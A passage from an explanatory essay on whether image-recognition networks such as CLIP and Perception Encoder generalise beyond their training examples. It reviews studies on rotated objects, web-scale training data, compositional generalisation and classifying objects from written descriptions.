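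Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven models from 2024 or earlier that connect pictures with text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.5% of the rotated objects right and GPT-4o got 84.8%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%, about the same as people with unlimited time. A model trained on examples could therefore match people on this test, though Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell whether Gemini recognised objects in a similar way to people or had seen more rotated objects in training.

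### How much newer networks have improved

The networks in *Perception Encoder* (2025) learned from 5.4 billion images paired with text. They classify pictures zero-shot, using only the class names. The table compares three sizes of these networks with ResNet-152.

| Network | Old ImageNet test | Rebuilt ImageNet test | ObjectNet, 113 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 29% |
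| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 83.5% | 77.9% | 84.7% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

ResNet-152 and the small Perception Encoder are equally accurate on ImageNet but 43 points apart on ObjectNet, so the improvement isn't just better classification in general. The large network also lost only about five points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, where the straight line from 2019 predicts a loss of nearly 11. Whether the size of the training collection explains these gains is a separate question.

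A network's ObjectNet score also depends on how many class names it has to choose from. When the large network had to choose among all 313 classes, its accuracy was 79.0%. The 95% accuracy for people was measured with yet another procedure, so the size of the remaining gap between networks and people is uncertain.

Other networks have reached similar levels. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a successor to DINOv2 that also learned its embeddings without labels. After its developers connected it to text, it scored 80.5% on ObjectNet, compared with 84.4% for a network of about the same size that had learned from images with text throughout. Training on video may also help. Adding 22 million videos with descriptions to the large Perception Encoder's training raised its ObjectNet score by 1.1 points and its ImageNet score by only 0.2. This may be because videos often show an object from several sides.

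Recent studies mostly no longer test whether a model can name a rotated object. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested whether models could judge the rotation itself. Nine open models were right 84% of the time about whether an object had turned, but only 37% to 39% of the time about how far, compared with 33% for guessing and about 90% for people. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern. A model can evidently recognise a chair at many angles without being able to tell how the chair has turned.

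Larger scenes cause more trouble than single objects. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna identified every scene from a familiar viewpoint, but only 31% when the camera had moved by at least 45 degrees. Guessing would give 25%, and a human observer scored 82%. The model's accuracy rose from 15% to 75% when scenes contained more landmarks. These questions depend on how several objects are arranged, so a model could fail them and still recognise a single overturned chair.

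### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model that is right 97% of the time may still be hard to rely on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown several coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Part of this drop would occur even if mistakes fell at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got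 wrong, so the scores understate how models do on easy questions in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses in current models.

These results don't fit step 4 well. A model may count the mugs correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, although the picture is equally far from the training data both times. Such models choose their words partly at random, so distance could at most affect how often they fail. A picture of coffee mugs also isn't obviously unfamiliar. The difficulty seems to come from what the question requires, such as checking each mug in turn. *HumanSightBench* adds that a low score doesn't show whether more data would help,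 which researchers could learn only by training a model on such data and testing it again.

### What networks output far from their data

Step 4 predicts that a network will be unreliable far from its examples, but not which answer it will give. For a very simple network, we can work this out. Suppose it classifies furniture by the height of its main surface, h, in centimetres, and training has produced these two scores:

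chair score = max(0, h − 40) − 2 × max(0, h − 45)

table score = max(0, h − 50)

The function max(0, …) is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At 45 centimetres, the chair score is 5 and the table score is 0, so the network classifies a kitchen chair correctly. Above 50 centimetres, no ReLU switches on or off, so both scores follow straight lines, with the chair score falling by one per centimetre and the table score rising by one. A lifeguard's chair with its seat at 150 centimetres therefore scores −100 as a chair and 100 as a table. The softmax converts these scores into near certainty that it is a table, although the network's training included no example near that height.

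In 2021, Xu and colleagues showed that, along any straight line leading away from the training data, the output of a simple ReLU network generally soon becomes a straight-line function. The network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true relationship is also a straight line in that direction. This result doesn't apply directly to photographs of unusual chairs. Pixel values stop at 255, so a photograph can't move away from the training data without limit, and turning a chair over doesn't move its picture along a straight line.

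Kang and colleagues studied deeper networks and more realistic changes, such as distorted images. They found instead that as inputs became less like the training data, the output often drifted towards the best constant guess. This is the answer that would give the lowest average loss if the network used it for every input. If 60% of the training pictures show chairs, 30% tables and 10% dogs, the best constant guess is a probability of 0.6 for "chair", 0.3 for "table" and 0.1 for "dog".

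The formula for the final layer, Wx + b, shows how this can happen. An unfamiliar picture may contain few of the patterns that the earlier layers respond to, and Kang and colleagues found that the embedding, x, tends to be smaller for such pictures. If x is close to zero, Wx is too, and the scores depend mostly on b, which is the same for every picture. Such a network will often be wrong about an unfamiliar chair, but its probabilities will be less extreme than usual, which an engineer could use as a warning.

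The poses that Alcorn and colleagues generated fit this pattern only in part. The network was less confident when it was wrong, typically giving its chosen label a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.41 when it was right. But 0.21 is still far above the roughly 0.001 that the best constant guess would give each of 1,000 classes of about equal size. Across the 30 objects, the network also gave 797 different wrong labels with a probability of at least 0.7. An odd view of an object can be far from the training pictures of its own class and still contain patterns typical of another class, like the legs of the stretcher. In that case the embedding needn't shrink, and the output needn't move towards a constant guess.

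### Three ways to get a chair wrong

A kitchen chair lying on its back, a Balans chair and a wooden horse with a backrest on its saddle could each fool a network, but for different reasons. The kitchen chair is a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar angle. The Balans chair is an unfamiliar kind of chair, even in a clear photograph from the front. The wooden horse resembles a chair but isn't one. A network could avoid one of these mistakes and still make the others, although people often treat all three as evidence of the same weakness.

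Step 4 predicts mistakes about unfamiliar views only if they are also far from the examples by the network's own measure of similarity. Such views were clearly far away in networks up to 2018, but mostly aren't in the largest networks of 2025, at least for household objects. Someone could defend step 4 by saying that these views are no longer far from the examples, but would need an independent measure of distance to show it. People rarely make mistakes about unfamiliar views if they have a second or two to look. They often do when they see a rotated object for 40 milliseconds, and sometimes when the view hides most of the object's shape.

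Mistakes about unfamiliar kinds of chair also follow from step 4, but there is less evidence on how common they are. ObjectNet includes unusual examples because the workers photographed whatever they owned, but its design doesn't separate the effect of these examples from that of rotation. A better test is Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things from populations that most collections under-represent. The large Perception Encoder was right 62.3% of the time on 58 of its classes, compared with 88.2% on ObjectNet. The two collections have different classes and labels, so the comparison only suggests that unfamiliar kinds of object are the harder problem for current networks. People also consistently misidentified some unusual examples in ObjectNet. Someone who has never seen a Balans chair might well take it for exercise equipment.

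The wooden horse is a problem for the argument as well as for the network. If a network judges by similarity to its examples, as in step 3, it should wrongly accept things that look very much like chairs. But such things are near the examples, where its verdicts are reliable according to step 4. Wu and colleagues compared two networks with simulated sitting, and both wrongly accepted an upright model that had no seat. More examples of chairs wouldn't correct this mistake. The network would need examples of things that look like chairs but are labelled as something else, or information about what chairs are for.

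People share this tendency to some extent, as Hampton found with the orange that looked and tasted like a lemon. A related confusion arose in ObjectNet. Despite the instructions, some workers who didn't have an object photographed a picture of it on a screen, and these made up 23% of the pictures sent in. Barbu and colleagues removed them, partly because networks recognised them very easily. Most people who saw a photograph of a screen showing a chair would probably call it a chair, even though the object photographed was a screen.

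## Does training on very large web collections remove the limit?

The large Perception Encoder, which learned from 5.4 billion captioned images, recognises household objects in odd positions about three times as often as ResNet-152 did. The training collection may be so large that it contains overturned chairs and nearly everything else in daily life, so few test pictures are far from the examples. In that case, step 4 would still be true but would matter less in practice. Another possibility is that the variety of the pictures led the network to learn regularities, such as how solid objects look when they turn, that also hold for things it never saw. Networks could then be reliable well beyond their examples.

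Researchers have mostly studied this question with CLIP, because they can retrain it on public collections and control what those collections contain.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing at least one of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 images for each term. Most of the terms came from English Wikipedia. They used no fixed list of classes, and nobody labelled the images for this purpose.

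Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly because people write very different things about similar pictures. It learned much faster when it only had to match each caption to its picture.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions. At each training step, the program takes 32,768 pictures with their captions and scales every embedding to a length of 1. It then calculates the dot product of every picture embedding with every caption embedding, which is their cosine similarity and lies between −1 and 1. For each picture, a softmax turns its similarities to all the captions into probabilities, and the program calculates the cross-entropy loss with the picture's own caption as the correct label. It does the same for each caption across all the pictures and averages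 the two losses.

The program multiplies the similarities by a factor before applying the softmax. This factor starts at about 14 and changes during training. Suppose there are only two pairs, and a photograph of a rocking chair has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to a caption about a dog. Multiplying by 14 turns these into 4.2 and 1.4, which gives the correct caption a probability of 0.94. Without the factor, the probability would be 0.55.

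To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a chair" and "a photo of a table". The phrase embeddings serve as the rows of W in an ordinary classifier. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

This is called zero-shot classification, but CLIP had almost certainly trained on many pictures of chairs with the word "chair" in their captions. Those captions act as loose labels, so success at zero-shot classification doesn't show that a network can learn a class without named examples.

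### Measuring robustness

Networks that do better on ordinary photographs also tend to do better on unusual ones. To separate robustness from this general improvement, Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 called effective robustness. It uses a shifted test set, which has the same classes as an ordinary test set but a different kind of picture, such as sketches or objects in unusual positions. A network's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the shifted set exceeds what its accuracy on the ordinary set predicts.

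Researchers first plot the two accuracies for many networks trained on ImageNet and fit a line or curve, β, through the points. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted test − β(accuracy on ordinary test)

To take invented numbers, suppose that for ImageNet networks, accuracy on sketches is typically 0.9 times accuracy on photographs, minus 40 percentage points. A network that gets 70% of photographs right should then get 23% of sketches right. If it gets 45%, its effective robustness is 22 points. Another network that gets 80% of photographs and 32% of sketches right has an effective robustness of zero, because 32% is what the line predicts.

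A high score shows that a network beats the trend, but it doesn't show why. The network may have learned more about shape, or its training collection may have included many sketches.

### Captions, training method or pictures

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP lost about 6 percentage points, while most ImageNet networks lost about 12. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated which part of CLIP's training caused the smaller drop. Earlier studies had shown that removing training images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone couldn't explain the difference.

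To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One picture labelled "rocking chair" had the title "Silent Rocker" and the tag "rockingchair". They used CLIP's method to train networks on these pictures and captions, and trained ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with class labels. Both kinds of network followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's effective robustness.

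Fang and colleagues then tried to get CLIP's robustness without training on captions. They used a collection of nearly 15 million captioned photographs on which CLIP's method was known to produce that robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which gave them rough labels for 1.7 million pictures, and used these to finish training the network as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP's method with all the captions. The wording of the class names made no real difference to effective robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's.

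Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. The first experiment is weaker evidence than the second because its networks performed poorly. The network trained on full captions recognised only 31.5% of ordinary test photographs and 2.7% of sketches, so any benefit from captions would have been hard to detect. The conclusion is also compatible with both explanations of CLIP's success, because a web collection is more varied than ImageNet and also contains more pictures that resemble the shifted tests.

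### Removing the closest lookalikes

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They compared LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, with a test set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of the sketches had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near duplicates in that collection, but only 35% of the sketches least similar to their nearest training image.

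Similarity to the training images predicts accuracy. To find out how much of CLIP's success depends on it, the researchers combined ImageNet with a deduplicated version of LAION containing about 200 million images. For each test sketch, they deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million images, and they trained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

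Removing close lookalikes of the test sketches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%, so the lookalikes accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point advantage, called its effective robustness. Similar pruning for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses, removed 266,000 images and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

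This is good evidence against the simplest form of step 4, in which reliability depends on the distance to the nearest example. However, the pruning limited only how close the nearest example could be, not how many examples could be about that close. A sketch of a chair might have one moderately similar picture in ImageNet and thousands of equally similar ones in the pruned web collection. That collection also still contained many sketches, though not the ones closest to the test images.

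### Removing a whole style

Some of the same researchers addressed this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They divided images into natural ones, mostly photographs, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train a program to tell the two kinds apart. Using this program, they found at least 11 million renditions in the collection that remained after the 2023 pruning for all the tests combined.

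They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the program had classified as natural with high confidence, and compared it with CLIP networks trained on the same number of other images. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
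| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. On most of the rendition tests, the network trained on natural images scored about 40% as high as one trained on random web images. This ratio stayed about the same for collections of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would have solved the problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles came largely from training on those styles.

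That is the best evidence for the view that web training mostly adds examples. But 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Part of this success may come from renditions that remained in the training data, since even a program whose selections are 98% correct would let in about a million wrong images. In the same study, a network trained on many photographs needed relatively few renditions to become good at recognising them, so the photographs had evidently taught it something that also applied to drawings.

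The network trained only on natural images also had as much effective robustness as ordinary CLIP on a group of natural test sets that includes ObjectNet. CLIP therefore doesn't need drawings to recognise objects in odd positions, although its training photographs presumably include some.

The 2023 and 2024 results can be reconciled. Deleting the sketches closest to a test sketch of a chair still leaves sketches of beds and bicycles in the training data. A network might learn from these how sketching changes an object's appearance, learn from photographs what chairs look like, and combine the two. It could not do this if all sketches were deleted.

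### How often a concept appears

Web collections contain far more pictures of some things than of others. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compares how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections with how well 34 models handled them. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, and the rest generated images. The main count includes an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate program also found the concept in the picture.

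For CLIP, average accuracy on a concept followed a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the concept's frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

In an invented example, accuracy is 30% for a concept with 1,000 training images, and b is 10 percentage points. Accuracy would then be 40% for a concept with 10,000 images and 50% for one with 100,000. The first ten-point increase corresponds to 9,000 more images and the second to 90,000 more.

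Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test data from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell overall, but the same pattern appeared. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images. The number of examples of a concept therefore matters even without the training images most like the test data.

Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. The difference seemed to shrink as models got larger.

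The study compares different concepts, so it doesn't show what adding more pictures of one concept would do. Wormsnakes may be difficult partly because they look like other small snakes. Frequency also doesn't measure how similar the pictures are, so a thousand nearly identical catalogue photographs count as much as a thousand photographs of chairs in every position. Because "chair" is a common word and chairs are common objects, the trend predicts high accuracy for chairs on average, but it doesn't predict whether a network will recognise a chair hanging from a ceiling. It does suggest that a network will have more trouble naming a Balans chair, which is presumably rare online.

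### New combinations of familiar parts

No collection, however large, can include every combination of objects and properties. A thousand kinds of object and a thousand adjectives make a million pairs. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, note that even in LAION-400M, plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing. Recognising familiar parts in a new combination is called compositional generalisation. A network that can do this goes beyond its examples in a way researchers can check.

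In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched two standard collections of captioned photographs for pictures of objects that had each appeared in CLIP's training data but never all together. CLIP had to find the picture that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a picture, and succeeded if the right answer was among its top ten. It did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones at finding pictures, and slightly worse at finding captions.

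Success depended on how often each object had appeared separately. For two objects, Wiedemer and colleagues multiplied the two frequencies and took the square root, so objects with 100 and 10,000 training images have a combined frequency of 1,000. One rare object therefore lowers the predicted success a lot, even if the other is very common.

The result shows that CLIP doesn't need an example of the whole scene, but the test was fairly easy. If a caption mentions a chair, a cake and an accordion, CLIP may find the picture by detecting the three objects, without representing how they are arranged. The training data may also have contained each pair of these objects together.

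### Sketches of things seen only in photographs

A harder test combines a familiar class with a familiar style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether CLIP could recognise sketches of dogs after training on photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats. They trained CLIP networks on collections of about the same size that differed in which styles and classes they included. The other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and simple doodles.

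| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| Photographs and the other styles | 30.1% |
| Photographs, the other styles, and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Photographs, the other styles, and sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

The fourth network had never trained on a sketch of a tested class, yet it recovered about 70% of the difference between the first network and the last. This supports the idea that a network can learn something general about drawings from varied examples. The remaining 7 points required sketches of the tested classes.

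The choice of classes shown as sketches also mattered. In the fourth row, those classes were not among the possible answers in the test. When they were included, accuracy was only 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training come from a few classes, such as "cat", the network may treat being a sketch as evidence for those classes and label a sketched dog "cat".

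Generalisation to doodles clearly failed. One network recognised 46.2% of doodles from classes whose doodles it had been trained on, but 0.7% from classes it had been trained on only in several other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that, in the network's inner layers, doodles shared fewer neurons with other images than the other styles shared with each other. The network had apparently learned to process doodles separately, so what it had learned about the other classes from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognise doodles of them.

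Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP's method consistently outperformed ordinary classification when both were trained on similar mixtures of styles. Captions may therefore matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded, though the choice of images made a large difference in both studies.

### More pictures or more variety

Uselis and colleagues compared the effects of quantity and variety by training networks on simple artificial images. Each network had to name two attributes of a picture, such as an object's colour and shape. In one test, each attribute had three values, and the training images paired each value with only two of the other attribute's three values. The network was almost perfect on these combinations, but on new ones its accuracy for at least one attribute fell sharply. With coloured digits, for example, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78%.

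Drops of 60% to 80% remained even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations. But in this test each colour appeared with only one shape. If every red thing is a square and every square is red, the pictures don't show whether the first label refers to colour or shape. More red squares could not settle this for a network, or for a person with no other information.

When the researchers instead included more of the possible combinations in training, accuracy on the rest rose. It passed 90% on most of the datasets when training covered over three quarters of the combinations. The embeddings also became close to additive, meaning the embedding of a coloured shape was roughly the sum of one list of numbers for the colour and another for the shape.

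Additive embeddings let a network classify combinations it has never seen. Suppose a red chair has the embedding (3, 1), a blue chair (3, 5) and a red table (7, 1). Changing red to blue adds 4 to the second number, so a blue table must be at (7, 5). A classifier that uses the first number for the kind of furniture and the second for the colour will get the blue table right. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the embeddings are perfectly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to learn a classifier that gets all the others right.

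Existing networks only partly have this structure. Using two combinations for each value, Uselis and colleagues got over 90% accuracy on new combinations for some attributes, but much less for others. CLIP was better with colour, and DINOv2 with shape. In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), they proved a converse result. For a simple classifier trained on some combinations to get every combination right, and to give the same probabilities whichever suitable combinations it trained on, the embeddings must be additive and different attributes must change them in perpendicular directions. In CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a similar network), accuracy on new combinations tended to be higher when the embeddings were closer to this pattern.

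Larger networks don't automatically generalise better. *COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual puzzles built from combinations of simple operations, found no notable improvement on new combinations when its networks grew from 1 million to 25 million adjustable numbers. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

A more recent study suggests that one limit will remain even at large scale. Many vision-language models are built by joining a separately trained vision network to a language model and then training the combination on pictures paired with text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) left a concept out of this paired training. The resulting model failed to recognise the concept, although the vision network and the language model had each already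 learned it.

Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to differences in what pictures and words record. The image embeddings of two city scenes had a similarity of 0.96, but the embeddings of their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night, had a similarity of only 0.44. A simple translation from one set of embeddings to the other will therefore make some errors, and the researchers expect larger models to have the same problem. Part of their evidence comes from relations such as Paris to France, which photographs can hardly show, so the mismatch may be smaller for chairs. But for the missing concept, learning the parts was not enough, and the model needed examples that connected them.

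### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The drop from 39.6% to 17.8% when renditions were missing, the effect of a concept's frequency and the failure with doodles all support the view that web training mainly adds examples. On this view, a network in 2026 is seldom shown anything in everyday use that is far from its examples, but it would still fail if it were. Other results suggest that variety teaches general regularities. Removing lookalikes had a small effect, CLIP succeeded with new combinations of objects, and the network trained on several styles learned to recognise sketches of classes it had seen only in other styles.

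Testing trained models on increasingly unusual pictures won't show whether training on very large web collections removes the limit. *OODBench* (2026) points out that after training on web data, the boundary between what is inside and outside the training distribution becomes ill-defined, and nobody can verify that a category lies outside it. A network that recognises a chair hanging from a ceiling may have seen similar examples during training.

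Researchers would have to control the training data instead. They could remove every picture of an overturned chair from a web collection but keep overturned tables, cars and toys, then train a large network and test it on overturned chairs. They would remove all overturned furniture in a second version and all overturned objects in a third, replacing the deleted pictures each time to keep the total the same. If accuracy collapsed in the first version, the network would have depended on examples of overturned chairs. If it collapsed only in the third, the network would have learned from other objects how turning an object over changes its appearance.

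Repeating the first version with a growing variety of other overturned objects would also help. If variety teaches a general rule, the network's accuracy should approach that of a network trained on overturned chairs. If accuracy stops improving well short of that, training still requires some examples of overturned chairs.

The evidence is mixed and comes from much smaller collections. In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues added odd poses of 30 objects to a network's training, but this barely helped with other objects of the same classes. Kempf and colleagues found that more varied training reduced the shortfall on the sketches they tested from about 25 points to 7. Their training sets contained at most about 10 million images, so a collection of billions might still remove the rest.

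## Can a class be given to a network in words instead of examples?

An engineer without photographs of Balans chairs could still describe one as having a forward-sloping seat, a knee rest and no back. If a network could pick out Balans chairs using that description, that would disprove step 2 of the argument, that a class can be given to a network only through labelled examples.

In 2009, Christoph Lampert and colleagues tried this with animals. They trained a program to detect 85 attributes, such as stripes, hooves and flippers, in photographs of 40 kinds of animal. The program then sorted photographs of ten other kinds, for which it had only a table of their attributes. For example, it could learn to detect spots from photographs of Dalmatians and then look for them on leopards. It was right about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

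The same method would work for furniture. Suppose a program has learned to detect seats, backs and legs, and gives a new picture probabilities of 0.9 for a seat, 0.2 for a back and 0.8 for legs. The list for "stool" has a seat and legs but no back, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.58. The list for "chair" has all three, so its score is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.14. The program answers "stool" even if none of its training pictures showed one. (Lampert and colleagues also corrected for how common each attribute is.)

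### Adding descriptions to a name

With attribute detectors, an engineer can describe a class only in words from a fixed list. CLIP accepts any phrase, but for zero-shot classification engineers usually give it only each class's name, as in "a photo of a chair".

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, added descriptions. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which visual features help to identify each class in a photograph. For a hen, these include a beak and feathers. They attached each feature to the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak", and averaged the results:

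score for a class = average similarity between the image and the class's phrases

On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP.

The descriptions may not have caused this. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced them with random words and strings of characters, so the text for a waffle might read "waffle, which has foot loud". The table shows average accuracy on eight collections of images.

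| Text compared with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name | 57.3% |
| Class name with GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% |
| Class name with random words and characters | 58.6% |
| Class name with another class's descriptions | 55.0% |
| Class name with a broad category, such as "food" | 59.0% |

Random words probably help because every phrase shifts the embedding of the class name a little, and averaging many phrases cancels out some of these shifts. But the meaning of the descriptions still matters, because descriptions of the wrong class made CLIP less accurate. Broad categories helped by settling ambiguities, such as whether a "boxer" is a dog or an athlete.

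The original gain also depended on the wording of the baseline prompt, which seems to account for most of it. With the smallest version of CLIP, Menon and Vondrick measured 58.5% accuracy on ImageNet with class names alone and 63.0% with descriptions, a gain of 4.5 points. Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" before the names and got 62.0% without descriptions and 63.1% with them, a gain of 1.1 points.

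All these phrases still include the class name. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, tested CLIP without it. Using only descriptions written by a language model, CLIP classified 11.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. With descriptions assigned to classes at random, it got 0.08%, about the same as guessing. So the descriptions carried information about the classes, but far less than the names, which gave 61.9% accuracy. For 200 species of bird, accuracy was 3.5% with descriptions alone and 51.7% with names.

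Ma and colleagues got much better results by choosing the descriptions carefully. For each picture, they used the class names to shortlist three classes, then picked the descriptions that best separated those classes in a set of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 50.1%, even though the final choice used no names. However, choosing at random from the shortlist would already be right up to a third of the time, and the method needed labelled examples to find the useful descriptions. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes a method in which a model writes each class description from ten pictures of that class. A classifier that receives only words can therefore be called zero-shot even when those words come from examples.

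CLIP may also use descriptions poorly because it compares a phrase with the whole picture. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *PEEB*, a classifier that finds the parts of a bird and compares each with its own description. When the class names were unknown, PEEB was ten times as accurate as CLIP. CLIP does badly in that situation, so PEEB could still make many mistakes.

### Finding objects by phrase

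*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer network from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in a picture. It learned from about 4 million different phrases, paired with pictures in which people or other programs had marked the matching objects. On a test with a very wide range of phrases, it reached 74% of the estimated human score.

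SAM 3 multiplies the probability that a picture contains anything matching a phrase by the probability that a particular object matches, assuming that something does. If these are 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.18, and a program that reports only objects above 0.5 will not report the object. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that this happens with phrases such as "transparent object". One part of the network responded to many of these concepts, but a low estimate for the whole picture could block every detection. A network that fails to follow a phrase may therefore still have learned what the phrase refers to.

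Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 with phrases for things that were not in the picture but that it could easily detect by mistake. In a smaller version of the experiment, adding 30 such phrases per picture improved its score for recognising whether something was present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. A network needs this kind of information to reject a wooden horse with a backrest, and here it came from labelled examples.

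Most everyday phrases have many examples in the training data. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) therefore assembles 100 collections of images with classes that are rare online or have unhelpful names, such as medical conditions, kinds of plastic, and the "block" and "set" in volleyball. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model scores higher by finding more of the right objects with fewer false alarms. SAM 3 scored 15.2 when given only the class names, and 36.5 after further training on ten examples of each class. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports high accuracy on some collections of medical images and almost complete failure on others.

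A class name isn't a definition, so Robicheaux and colleagues also gave two models written instructions describing each class. Qwen 2.5 VL's score rose from 5.4 to 7.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 13.3 to 6.1. GroundingDINO, a network built to find objects, improved from 15.7 to 33.3 after training on ten examples per class.

The apparent advantage of examples over words may have more to do with the difference between prompting and training. Examples helped when researchers used them to change a network's weights, but nobody trained a network on the written instructions in the same way. When Gemini received example pictures in its prompt instead of instructions, it scored 9.2, which was also worse than with names alone. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to find objects only from prompts in a rigid format, which made extra information hard to use. Both models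 date from early 2025.

### When a picture contradicts what a model knows

A model applying a written definition has to check each condition against the picture. It could instead recognise the object and judge the conditions from what it knows about such objects. For ordinary chairs, both methods give the same answers. Researchers need pictures of familiar objects with unfamiliar features to tell the two methods apart.

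In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg, such as a three-legged chicken and a five-legged puma. They asked five then-leading models how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.1% of the time, though they had correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. The models also miscounted the stripes on altered logos and flags. Across seven kinds of picture, about three quarters of their answers matched the usual number or another answer that the researchers had predicted.

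Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings from vision networks of the kind these models use, and it got the leg-counting task right 95% of the time. This suggests the vision networks were not the main problem, since the embeddings contained the information but the models didn't use it. Instructing the models to rely only on the image barely helped, and showing them examples of altered animals with the correct counts didn't help.

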